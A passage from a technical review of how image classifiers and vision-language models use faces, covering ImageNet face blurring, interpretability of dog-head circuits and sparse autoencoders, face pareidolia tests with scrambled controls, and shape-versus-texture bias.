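Networks trained to recognize objects contain enough information to detect human faces. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, took five ImageNet networks, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer to sort pictures into faces and objects. All five got more than 97% right on new pictures. Their accuracy fell by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points when the faces were upside down, which the researchers compare to the well-known difficulty people have with upside-down faces.

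The comparison with people is less certain than the accuracy results. Accuracy fell on upside-down faces but stayed about the same or rose slightly on upside-down objects. This may be because the retrained layer learned what upright faces look like. Turning any picture over would then make it look less like a face, leading to more mistakes on faces and fewer on objects.

It is also unclear how much exposure to human faces these networks had in training. Zhao and colleagues write that all the faces in the training pictures were blurred. But they took the networks from PyTorch, a standard software library. Yang and colleagues tested PyTorch's versions of the same five designs and describe them as trained on the original, unblurred pictures. A second experiment, with networks trained on a different, smaller collection, gave similar results, even without the pictures of animals.

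### The dog-head circuit

Tracing how a classifier builds its detectors gives stronger evidence that it uses faces as faces. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, unit by unit and found one unit that responded to dogs' heads from any angle. They checked this by collecting the pictures that activated the unit most and by generating a picture from scratch to activate it as strongly as possible. The generated picture also showed parts of dog heads.

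They then worked backwards through the weights. An earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The researchers found two mirrored pathways spanning several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Units in each pathway inhibited their counterparts in the other. Both pathways then excited the same units, which responded to a head facing either way.

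A made-up example shows why the inhibition matters. Let a be 1 if there is a snout to the left of the eyes, and b be 1 if there is one to the right. The left-facing unit computes max(0, a − b), the right-facing unit computes max(0, b − a), and the final unit adds the two. For comparison, the last column shows a cruder detector that simply adds a and b.

| Picture | a | b | Left-facing unit | Right-facing unit | Final unit | Cruder detector |
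|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled head, with pieces of snout on both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both detectors find the real heads, but only the detector with the two pathways rejects the scrambled head. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this more elaborate detector, because one that looked for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been easier to build. Similarly, they found that units for a head with a neck detect the head only on the correct side of the neck.

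This is the best evidence so far that a classifier represents a dog's face as an arrangement of parts, but it's much weaker evidence about how the classifier chooses a label. Eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors through routes that skip the two pathways. Olah and colleagues did not measure how much each route contributes, or how much the score for "basset" depends on the head detectors. A unit that responds to all dog heads can help separate dogs from cars without helping to separate bassets from rottweilers. They planned to test their account by editing the weights, but hadn't yet done so.

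InceptionV1 also has units that respond to several unrelated things, which Olah and colleagues call polysemantic. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers also found a layer with a dedicated car detector whose output the next layer spread over many units, most of which mainly detected dogs. They suspect that this saves units, and that it does little harm because dogs and cars seldom appear at the same place in a picture. A researcher studying faces who switches off a "dog unit" could therefore also remove information about cars.

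### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these mixed signals. Suppose unit 1 is active for both cat faces and cars, unit 2 only for cat faces, and unit 3 only for cars. Then units 1 and 2 together mean a cat face, and units 1 and 3 together mean a car. The autoencoder learns to represent each such combination with its own number, called a feature.

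Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a simple version. The classifier, a convolutional network, sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature maps form a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 768 numbers at each position. Let x be the list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder first computes 8,192 features,

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc),

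and then tries to rebuild x from them:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

(mean squared difference between x̂ and x) + 0.01 · (mean of |z|).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each position with only a few of its 8,192 features. Sharma's reconstruction preserved 99.8% of the variance in the original numbers.

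The autoencoder's features have no labels, so Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated each one most. Some features were for landing gear, rows of cabin windows or the cockpit area of old warplanes. Many responded to more than one thing. For example, the cockpit feature was sometimes active on the nose of the plane, and one feature for rear landing gear also responded to engines, but only on Boeing 737s.

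To test whether the classifier used a feature, Sharma set it to zero, rebuilt x from the remaining features, and let the classifier finish its calculation. As controls, Sharma switched off a random feature instead, and separately rebuilt x with every feature left on, because rebuilding alone might change the output. Sharma tested eight features, chosen because they were easy to interpret, and concluded that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several features and parts of the picture. The classifier might therefore be using landing gear to recognize a plane even if switching off that feature doesn't change the label, because the plane's windows, wings and engines are still there.

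Changing a feature can affect the label when the choice is between similar categories. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to a CLIP vision transformer, with 24,576 features, and tested it on bird species. Adjusting features for traits such as beak shape or plumage colour, while leaving other traits alone, changed the classification in predictable ways. A beak is part of a bird's face, so this is direct evidence that a classifier can use part of an animal's face, as well as its plumage.

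Adjusting a beak feature can add evidence for another species as well as remove evidence, so it is a different test from switching off a landing-gear feature. Neither experiment tested whether the classifier uses the arrangement of parts in a whole face, as the dog-head circuit appears to.

These features seem to be more than patterns people read into a gallery of patches. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that they help with recognising pictures unlike those in the training data, and that researchers can use them to steer what an image generator draws. But a sparse autoencoder is added to the network, and the classifier itself never computes its features. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead makes CLIP's own output sparse during training. It reports that the resulting features are about as easy to interpret as an autoencoder's, preserve CLIP's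 performance better, and still work for both text and pictures. Switching off a face feature in such a model would test the classifier directly, with no reconstruction in between.

### Hiding the human faces in ImageNet

The largest experiment on whether classifiers need faces came from an effort to protect the privacy of people who appear in ImageNet. Yang and colleagues needed to know whether hiding those people's faces would spoil ImageNet as a test. They ran a commercial face detector over all 1,431,093 pictures, then paid online workers to correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures (17%).

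The faces were spread very unevenly across the categories. At least one face appeared in 97.5% of the pictures of bridegrooms, 59% of those of clothing and 48% of those of musical instruments, but in fewer than 2% of those of birds or insects. In 106 of the 1,000 categories, more than half the pictures had a face.

The researchers made two altered copies of ImageNet. In one they blurred every face, with soft edges so that no outline of a box remained. In the other they covered each face with a grey rectangle. They then trained 15 convolutional networks from scratch on each version, three times each, and tested every network on new pictures that had the same treatment as its training pictures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring label is correct:

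| Network | Original | Faces blurred | Faces covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.0% | 55.8% | 55.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.7% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| ResNet50 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 74.9% |
| ResNet152 | 77.9% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 70.0% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points with blurred faces and 0.9 with covered faces (the averages in the table are rounded). Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring labels, fell by 0.4 and 0.7 points.

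These averages include the 83% of pictures that had no face to hide. If the whole loss fell on the other 17%, the loss on those pictures would be roughly four points for blurring and five for covering. That is a larger effect, but the networks still usually didn't need the face to classify the picture.

Blurring faces reduced accuracy much more for some categories than for others. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.7 points for masks, 8.9 for harmonicas and 6.0 for snorkels. People wear or hold these objects against their faces, and the blurred boxes covered between a quarter and a third of the object itself. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because the blurring partly hid the objects, whether or not seeing a face would have helped. Across all categories, the loss rose with the blurred share of the picture, from 0.3 points where it was under 1% to 4.0 points where it was 8% or more.

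### Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies

With human faces blurred, accuracy fell by 12.8 points on Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 points on Siberian huskies. These changes are not good evidence about dogs' faces. Most pictures in the two categories contain no human face, so there was little to blur.

| | Top-1, original | Top-1, blurred | Top-5, original | Top-5, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eskimo dog | 50.8% | 38.0% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
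| Siberian husky | 46.3% | 63.2% | 97.0% | 97.2% |

Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies look so alike that the networks' choice between them is nearly arbitrary. Networks trained on the original pictures tended to choose "Eskimo dog" and those trained on the blurred pictures tended to choose "Siberian husky", so accuracy fell for the first category and rose for the second. The pair's average top-1 accuracy rose by about two points, and top-5 accuracy, which doesn't depend on which of the two comes first, hardly changed. The same thing happened with projectiles and missiles, which have even less to do with faces.

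A result for one breed means little without results for the breeds it is easily confused with. Someone who tested only Eskimo dogs would have seen a drop of almost 13 points and could have concluded that hiding faces badly damages the recognition of dogs.

### Networks that had learned with visible faces

Yang and colleagues trained new networks on the altered pictures, so their main results don't show whether a network trained on the originals depended on faces. The same problem applies to the networks in the previous section that were trained with people's favourite regions blurred.

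The researchers largely answer this objection in an appendix to the study. They took 24 networks already trained on the original pictures and tested them on pictures with the faces hidden, without retraining them. Top-5 accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points when the faces were blurred, 1.1 when grey rectangles covered them and up to 1.5 when the rectangles were brightly coloured. These losses are somewhat larger than the 0.4 and 0.7 points for the retrained networks, so retraining helped a little. But the extra loss is small, and the unfamiliar rectangles must have caused some of it, because their colour made a difference even though a blue rectangle hides no more of a face than a grey one.

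Blurring the faces in ImageNet also made little difference to how well networks later learned about faces. Yang and colleagues took networks trained on either the original or the blurred images and trained them further on 5,000 celebrity portraits, to recognise things like smiles and glasses. Averaged over eight network designs, the networks first trained on blurred faces scored 53.6 out of 100, and those first trained on the originals scored 53.1. Results for individual designs varied by several points in both directions. The researchers suggest that the networks may have learned only general, low-level features from ImageNet and everything specific to faces from the portraits.

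So convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rarely need human faces to identify the object in an image, though they may still use them. The experiment included no vision transformers.

### Removing an animal's face

Human faces are mostly incidental to ImageNet's labels, but a dog's face is part of the object being classified. Yang and colleagues deliberately left animals' faces visible. In 50 pictures of bassets, the face detector had marked ten human faces that weren't there, and the workers removed all ten marks. In 50 pictures of gorillas, it had marked 32 such faces, and the workers removed 25 of the marks.

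Zeiler and Fergus gave an early example of covering a dog's face in their 2013 paper, which introduced the sliding grey square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the network's top label was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of an Afghan hound among people, the most active feature map responded to faces, but the score for the hound depended on the dog. The network therefore needed the dog's face to identify the Pomeranian, at least when a grey square replaced it, but encoded faces in the other photograph without relying on them to identify the hound. However, these are two illustrations from one old network, and the tennis ball was an obvious alternative label.

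Prince and colleagues tested many more pictures, but they removed units from the network instead of faces from the pictures. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet without labels, by teaching it to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Then they identified the units that responded more to human faces than to bodies, scenes, words and objects. They next trained a layer on top to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with a top-5 accuracy of 61.5%.

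When Prince and colleagues set all the face-selective units to zero, the categories that lost the most accuracy included several dog breeds and things that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Top-5 accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. When they set the scene-selective units to zero instead, accuracy on those ten categories rose by 2.4 points. They chose the ten categories with one set of pictures and measured the drop with another, so the size of the drop isn't a result of picking categories that did badly by chance.

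They also silenced random groups of units of the same size. This did not hurt some categories much more than others, so it is unlikely that dog recognition got worse simply because a damaged network is worse at fine distinctions. The network thus used its face-selective units to recognise dogs and, for some breeds, depended on them as a group.

Silencing face-selective units could remove a good deal of information about animals in general, so the result for dogs doesn't show that the network needed their faces. The researchers picked the units for their response to human faces, and the categories that activated them most generally lost the most accuracy, with a correlation of −0.61 between activity and the change in accuracy. But a unit that responds more strongly to a person's face than to a guitar might respond to a dog because of its eyes and nose, its rounded head or its fur. In *Self-supervised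 learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) compared face- and scene-selective units in similar networks with the corresponding areas of the human brain. They tested for preferences for curved shapes, living things and the shapes of faces, among others, and the units reproduced most of the brain's preferences.

This may help explain why silencing the units did so much more damage than hiding human faces. The figures also differ in scope, since 53.2 points is the average for the ten worst categories and Yang and colleagues' figures are averages over all 1,000. Showing the same network dogs with their heads covered could separate the effect of the dog's face from that of the rest of the dog. If the face-selective units still responded, they would be responding to something other than the face.

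## How models label objects that look like faces

A dog's face is hard to separate from its fur and the shape of its head. An electrical outlet shares little with a face except that its two slots sit above a hole, roughly like two eyes above a mouth. If a network treats the outlet as a face, that arrangement is a plausible reason. Pareidolia is also a good test because people are known to see a face in the outlet while still recognizing it as an outlet.

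### Face detectors and animal faces

Hamilton, Stent and colleagues built FacesInThings, the largest collection of pictures of objects that look like faces, for their 2024 paper *Seeing Faces in Things*. They searched 5.85 billion captioned pictures from the web for phrases like "accidental faces", discarded any with a real human or animal face, and drew a box around each illusory face in the remaining 5,000 or so. They also noted what kind of being each face resembles and how easy it is to spot.

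They then tested RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on photographs of people. The score was average precision, which is 100% if a detector finds every marked face and nothing else. The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, built on different networks, before and after further training:

| Further training on | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% | 2.8% |
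| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues write that training on animal faces closes about half the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. This holds for the ResNet-50 version, where (15.4 − 3.6) / (27.1 − 3.6) = 0.50, but the same calculation gives only 0.29 for the MobileNet version. Other changes to the training pictures, such as adding fog or filtering out most of the texture, helped a little at best.

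Animal faces vary much more than human faces in colour and structure, so a detector trained on them has to accept a wider range of things as eyes and noses. The researchers suggest that people see faces in objects partly because their ancestors needed to notice animals, though the experiment can't test that. It does show that whether a detector responds to an outlet depends heavily on which faces it was trained on. An ImageNet classifier has to learn hundreds of animal categories, so it may respond to outlets more readily than a human-face detector.

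Hamilton and colleagues also explain why people don't see faces in every textured surface. Suppose a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region, and a random picture has on average λ features of each kind per region. A region fits if it contains exactly one feature of the right kind, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the other three kinds, which has probability e^(−3λ). For all four regions together,

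P = (λe^(−λ) · e^(−3λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ).

The formula predicts that face detections peak at λ = 1/4. With fewer features there is too little to form a face, and with more there is too much clutter. People counting faces in random noise patterns reported the most at medium complexity, as did the retrained detectors. This is only weak evidence that people and detectors use the same cues, because the formula predicts a peak for anything that looks for several features in fixed places.

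People also differ in how strongly they see these faces. Villani and Maiello (2026), in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, point out that the difficulty labels in FacesInThings come from a single person. They showed 75 of the pictures to seven people, whose responses mostly matched the labels. These people found fewer of the faces marked as hard and took longer to find them. Retrained versions of RetinaFace were also less confident about those faces.

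### Training on faces, objects or both

Gupta and Dobs asked what kind of training makes a network respond to objects that look like faces the way people do. They compared five networks of the same design, VGG16. The training pictures showed 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. Some networks had to tell the people apart, some had to tell the objects apart, and some had to do both. For two of the networks, one task was simplified by giving all the people the single label "face" or all the objects the single label "object".

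The researchers first compared the networks with the brain, using 96 pictures (32 real faces, 32 face-like objects and 32 similar objects without a face). They measured how differently a network responded to the two pictures in each pair, did the same with the brain recordings, and correlated the two sets of differences. Networks that had learned object categories matched the brain better, with peak correlations of 0.13 or 0.14, compared with 0.07 or 0.08 for the others. Learning to tell people apart made no difference. These correlations cover all 96 pictures, however, so they are weak evidence about pareidolia in particular.

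Next, Gupta and Dobs gave each network a new output that chose between "face" and "object". They retrained only the layers after the convolutional ones, on 1,000 faces and 1,000 objects, and made occlusion maps for the 32 face-like objects. By hand, they marked the "eyes", the "mouth" and the whole "face" in each picture. For each region they calculated

ratio = (pixels where covering the picture lowered the score) / (all pixels in the region).

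These are the average ratios for the answer "face":

| Network trained to tell apart | Eyes | Mouth | Whole face |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, and objects | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Objects only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| People only | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Objects, with all people labelled "face" | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| People, with all objects labelled "object" | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Only the network trained to recognise both people and objects relied on the eyes. In the network trained only on objects, the eyes counted less towards "face" (0.42) than towards "object" (0.56).

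The ratio is easy to misread because it ignores the size of each effect. Suppose an eye region has 100 pixels, and covering the picture at 72 of them lowers the "face" score by 0.01, while covering it at the other 28 raises the score by 0.1. The ratio is 0.72, although on balance the region counts against "face". A ratio near 0.5 means no consistent effect. Since there are only two possible answers, whatever lowers one score should raise the other, so the ratios for "face" and "object" should add up to about 1. The reported ratios do (0.42 + 0.56 = 0.98), so the second adds little independent evidence.

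The object-only network also used the face to some extent, since its ratio for the mouth was 0.64, so the result is mainly about eyes. It comes from one network of each kind and 32 pictures. It also describes how a newly trained output uses the network's activity, which may differ from how the network produced its original labels.

Gupta and Dobs regard reliance on the eyes as humanlike, and cite earlier evidence that people depend on the eyes in these pictures. But Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, found that the "eyes" alone did not explain people's ratings of the pictures. People also found it much harder to see a face when the researchers cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them. By contrast, face-selective cells in eight macaques still responded more strongly to face-like objects than to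 similar objects without a face after the shuffling, and this preference came mostly from the quarters that contained the "eyes".

A system can respond selectively to face-like objects, and depend mainly on their eyes, without needing the arrangement that makes people see a face. A map that is bright on the "eyes" of an outlet doesn't show whether the system needs that arrangement, but testing it on a scrambled picture can.

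### Three control images

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) ran this kind of test on six models. They cropped the face-like regions from FacesInThings and asked each model to choose one of five labels: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Of the 4,522 regions, 1,114 were annotated as looking human and 3,408 as looking like something else. The researchers focused on the second group, where "human" doesn't match the annotation.

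Three of the six models are vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM), and two are versions of CLIP. The sixth is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It takes no text, so Chen and colleagues averaged its outputs for all the regions in each category, leaving out the region being tested, and assigned each picture to the category with the most similar average.

For 400 of the regions, the researchers made three control images from the same photograph:

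- a crop of the background, away from any marked face,
- the region cut into an 8 by 8 grid of tiles and shuffled, which keeps the colours and small details but breaks up the arrangement,
- a plain patch in the region's average colour.

The following table shows how often each model answered "human" when the question described the labels as kinds of face ("a human face", "an animal face" and so on). The last column is for photographs of real people.

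| Model | Face-like region | Background | Scrambled | Plain colour | Real face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% | 70.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% | not tested |
| Vision transformer | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% | not tested |

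From the first column alone, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL look much alike. To separate them, Chen and colleagues define pareidolic selectivity as

Δ_c = p_region − p_c,

where p is the share of "human" answers and c is one of the controls. For LLaVA-1.5, the selectivity is 59.0 − 25.0 = 34 percentage points against scrambled regions and 59 points against plain patches. For Qwen2-VL it is 51.2 − 59.0 = −7.8 points against scrambled regions and −48.8 against plain patches. LLaVA-1.5 therefore used the arrangement, while Qwen2-VL was more likely to answer "human" without it.

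The 34-point difference is the best estimate of how much the arrangement affected LLaVA-1.5's labels. The model still labeled 25% of the scrambled regions human, possibly because some details survive the shuffling. Each tile is an eighth as wide as the region, large enough to hold a small "eye".

SmolVLM called about 19 of the 400 intact regions human, but only one of the scrambled ones. Its selectivity against scrambled regions was therefore 4.5 points, which is close to the maximum because selectivity can't exceed the share of intact regions called human. It also recognised nearly all the real faces, so its answers distinguished real faces from illusory ones, much as people do.

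Qwen2-VL's answers about plain patches did not depend on the patches. When Chen and colleagues asked the same question without a picture, it still answered "human", even after they moved "human" to the end of the list. When they asked it to describe 20 of the patches in its own words, it described a person every time, typically one standing in a room with a white wall. LLaVA-1.5 described a wall, and SmolVLM described a solid colour.

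CLIP's preference for scrambled regions has a different cause. CLIP always returns the closest text, however poor the match, and no picture closely matches "none of the above". Chen and colleagues suggest that local details resembling parts of a face might tip the choice towards "human", because many networks rely on local texture. But the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, also answered "human" for 84% of heavily blurred regions, which have little local detail. Drawing a grid of lines over the intact regions raised its share of "human" answers from 19% to 72%. It seems at least as likely that "a human face" was the nearest of five poor matches for almost any unusual picture.

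Face detectors rarely found faces in these regions. A version of RetinaFace found a face in 1.1% of them. YOLOv8, a general object detector, found a person in 8.6%, but for the 400 regions with controls, it found people as often in the background crops as in the regions themselves.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the high rates for LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and the larger CLIP model that, for these models, "a face is a human face by default". They attribute this to training on captioned pictures, where the word "face" usually refers to a person's face. In CLIP's text encoder, "a face" is closer to "a human face" than to any of the other four labels. The explanation fits LLaVA-1.5 best, since it answered "human" for 45% of the faces annotated as animals and its answers followed the arrangement. For Qwen2-VL, a general tendency to answer "human" explains the figures just as well. The face-type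 labels are also a matter of judgement, and another annotator might have called some of the cartoon faces human.

### How the wording changes the result

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the same pictures and different wordings. One gave only the five names. Another broadened "human" to "a human face or human-like face pattern" and also told the vision-language models that the picture might contain a face-like pattern. For CLIP, they also tried four texts per label, with concrete descriptions of "other" such as "household objects without a face". The table gives the selectivity against scrambled regions, in percentage points:

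| Model | Names only | Kinds of face | Broader definitions | Four texts per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +5.2 | +34.0 | −3.8 | |
| Qwen2-VL | −2.0 | −7.8 | −18.2 | |
| SmolVLM | +3.8 | +4.5 | +5.5 | |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | −18.8 | −67.2 | −67.0 | +14.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | −9.0 | −43.0 | −65.0 | +15.8 |

With the broader definitions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 96% of the face-like regions and for every scrambled region and plain patch. The definitions alone may explain the answers for face-like regions, since an outlet arguably does have a human-like face pattern, but they can't explain the answers for plain patches, which have no pattern. A researcher who tested only face-like regions would have picked this wording as the best way to bring out the model's pareidolia, even though it eliminated the model's selectivity for those regions.

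The four texts made CLIP selective by leading it to label more of the control images "other." On the full collection, the smaller model labeled 0.5% of scrambled regions "other" with the single texts and 62% with the four texts. But the larger model's selectivity depends on how the researchers destroy the arrangement. When they scrambled a picture's wave patterns instead of its tiles, the model labeled 58% of the results human, compared with 35.5% of the intact regions.

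The "human" label also depended partly on the choices offered, which were four kinds of face and "none of the above". Qwen2-VL labelled 59% of scrambled regions "human" when it had to choose one of these five labels. When it described 20 scrambled regions freely, it mentioned a face or a person in only one and otherwise wrote about things like mosaics and tiles.

People's answers also change with the question. Robinson (2025) found that people who compared pictures for similarity placed illusory faces between real faces and objects, while people who sorted the pictures into categories mostly called the illusory faces objects. A fair comparison between people and models should therefore use the same question for both.

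### Larger and newer models

The models in Chen and colleagues' study are small and far behind current models. The largest, LLaVA-1.5, has 7 billion weights. The test requires only a model's answers, so anyone could run it on the leading commercial models. There are several partial tests, but nobody seems to have published results with all three controls.

In *Comparing ChatGPT with human perceptions of illusory faces*, Kramer (2025) asked ChatGPT about illusory faces that people had already rated. Its answers mentioned the faces, and its labels for their sex, age and emotion were related to people's most common answers. Like people, it labelled more of the faces male than female. ChatGPT agreed with people more closely than most of the models Chen and colleagues tested, but its answers don't show how it would have labelled scrambled versions of the same pictures.

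Models may answer differently when the question doesn't mention faces. The blogger altunenes asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, to name the three most prominent objects in a few pictures of things that look like faces. It mostly named the real objects, such as cables or parts of a church, and usually reported a face only when the picture was blurred. For one round object, it reported a face with or without the blur. A person might also list the cables first, so naming them is a reasonable answer.

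Krútilová, in *Faces from Fragments*, compared two questions directly. She used 13 newly made faces reduced to patches of black and white, the same faces upside down, and eight objects in the same style. The table shows how often people and models reported a face:

| | Upright face | Upside-down face | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 94.4% | 73.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini, asked whether there is a face | 100% | 100% | 25.0% |
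| Gemini, asked for a description | 100% | 76.9% | 12.5% |
| CLIP | 100% | 38.5% | 0.0% |

Gemini reported more faces when asked about them, as LLaVA-1.5 did when the prompt mentioned face-like patterns. But there were only eight objects, so the difference between 25% and 12.5% is one picture. The upside-down faces are better evidence, because the answers for three of the 13 changed with the question.

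Much larger models make errors similar to Qwen2-VL's descriptions of people who aren't there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others about pictures they had not supplied. On average, the models described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time, without any sign of doubt. The questions implied that there was a picture, so this differs somewhat from describing a person in a plain patch. Still, even a large model's confident description of a face is poor evidence that the model used the picture.

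Large models may also recognise a famous picture and repeat what people usually say about it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many models give the usual answer to a classic visual illusion even after the researchers reversed the part of the picture that causes it. Well-known pictures of illusory faces could have the same problem, so new photographs would be a better test.

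The most recent study of this kind did not include faces, but it used new drawings, control images and several prompt wordings. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 25 illusions. In the Kanizsa figure, people see a triangle between three notched discs. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the illusory triangle, the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. For other illusions, their answers did depend on the drawing. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. When Watanabe switched the arrowheads, Sonnet also switched which line it said looked longer.

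The wording of the question again made a large difference. The models often gave the illusory answer when Watanabe asked how a figure looked, even after he had told them the truth, but Sonnet did so less than 1% of the time when he asked for the physical fact. Chen and colleagues' question could be read either way, since "human" might mean that an outlet looks like a human face or that the picture shows one. Asking about each separately, with the same scrambled and plain controls, would show whether a current model can say that an outlet looks like a face without mistaking it for a person.

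## Whether classifiers go by shape or by texture

Researchers have scrambled and repainted pictures of faces and whole objects to test whether classifiers recognise objects by their shape or their surface texture. A dog's face provides both cues, because it has two eyes above a nose and is covered in short fur.

### Outline, ear and fur

A cat's global shape is its outline and the overall arrangement of its parts. Its local shape is the form of individual parts, such as a pointed ear. Its texture is the fine pattern of its fur, which looks much the same wherever you sample it. The boundary between shape and texture isn't sharp. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a picture crammed with bottles, which works as a texture even though a single bottle has a shape.

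Earlier studies gave reason to doubt that image classifiers rely mainly on shape. They found that networks were poor at recognising sketches, yet could still classify pictures after researchers had destroyed the overall shape. There are also good reasons to expect classifiers to use shape. People can recognise an animal in a line drawing or a cave painting, which have hardly any texture, and psychologists have found that shape matters more than size or texture when people recognise objects. Convolutional networks are usually described as combining edges into parts and parts into objects, which also suggests shape, but a late unit could just as well respond to a large expanse of fur.

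### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues put the two cues in conflict by making images with the shape of one category and the texture of another, which they called cue-conflict images. They started with 160 pictures of objects, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. They then used a technique called style transfer to combine an object picture with a texture picture, for example a cat with elephant skin.

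Style transfer adjusts a picture until a network's activity resembles its activity for both sources, in different respects. For the cat, the activity has to match position by position, which preserves the layout. For the elephant skin, only certain statistics have to match:

G_kl = Σ_ij A^k_ij · A^l_ij,

where A^k is the k-th feature map, as in Grad-CAM. G_kl is large if patterns k and l tend to occur at the same positions, but the sum discards which positions those are.

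The researchers made 1,280 of these images. In 80 of them, the shape and the texture came from the same category, so they left those out. For the rest they calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network assigns 12 of 100 cue-conflict images to the shape's category, 48 to the texture's category, and 40 to some other category. Its shape bias is 12/60, or 20%, because the calculation excludes the 40 images assigned to other categories.

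Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images:

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks had classified the original objects and textures correctly, so they could recognise either cue in an ordinary picture. They differed so much from people that "texture bias" became a standard description of convolutional networks.

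The preference for texture was not built into the networks' design. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, its shape bias rose to 81%. Firestone cites this retraining. The preference was also weaker when the researchers combined shape and texture by simply filling a silhouette with another category's texture.

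### Recognition from small patches

A network can do well on ImageNet with hardly any global shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed a ResNet-50 so that it scores each small patch of the picture separately and then takes the average:

score for label c = (1/P) · Σ_p w_c · h(p),

where P is the number of patches, h(p) is a list of 2,048 numbers describing patch p, and w_c contains the weights for label c. They called the result a BagNet. Funke and colleagues' second network, the one that could not follow an outline all the way round, had the same kind of restriction.

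A BagNet averages the evidence from its patches, so its output doesn't depend on where they are. Five separate wheels would therefore be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than an actual bicycle, which has only two. Even so, with patches 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, a BagNet's top-5 accuracy was 87.6%. With 17-pixel patches it was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

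The patches a BagNet sees can contain more than texture. Animals' eyes and legs, which are local shapes, often contributed a lot to the score. A BagNet can use a dog's eye, but it can't use the arrangement of the eyes and nose if the face is much larger than a patch.

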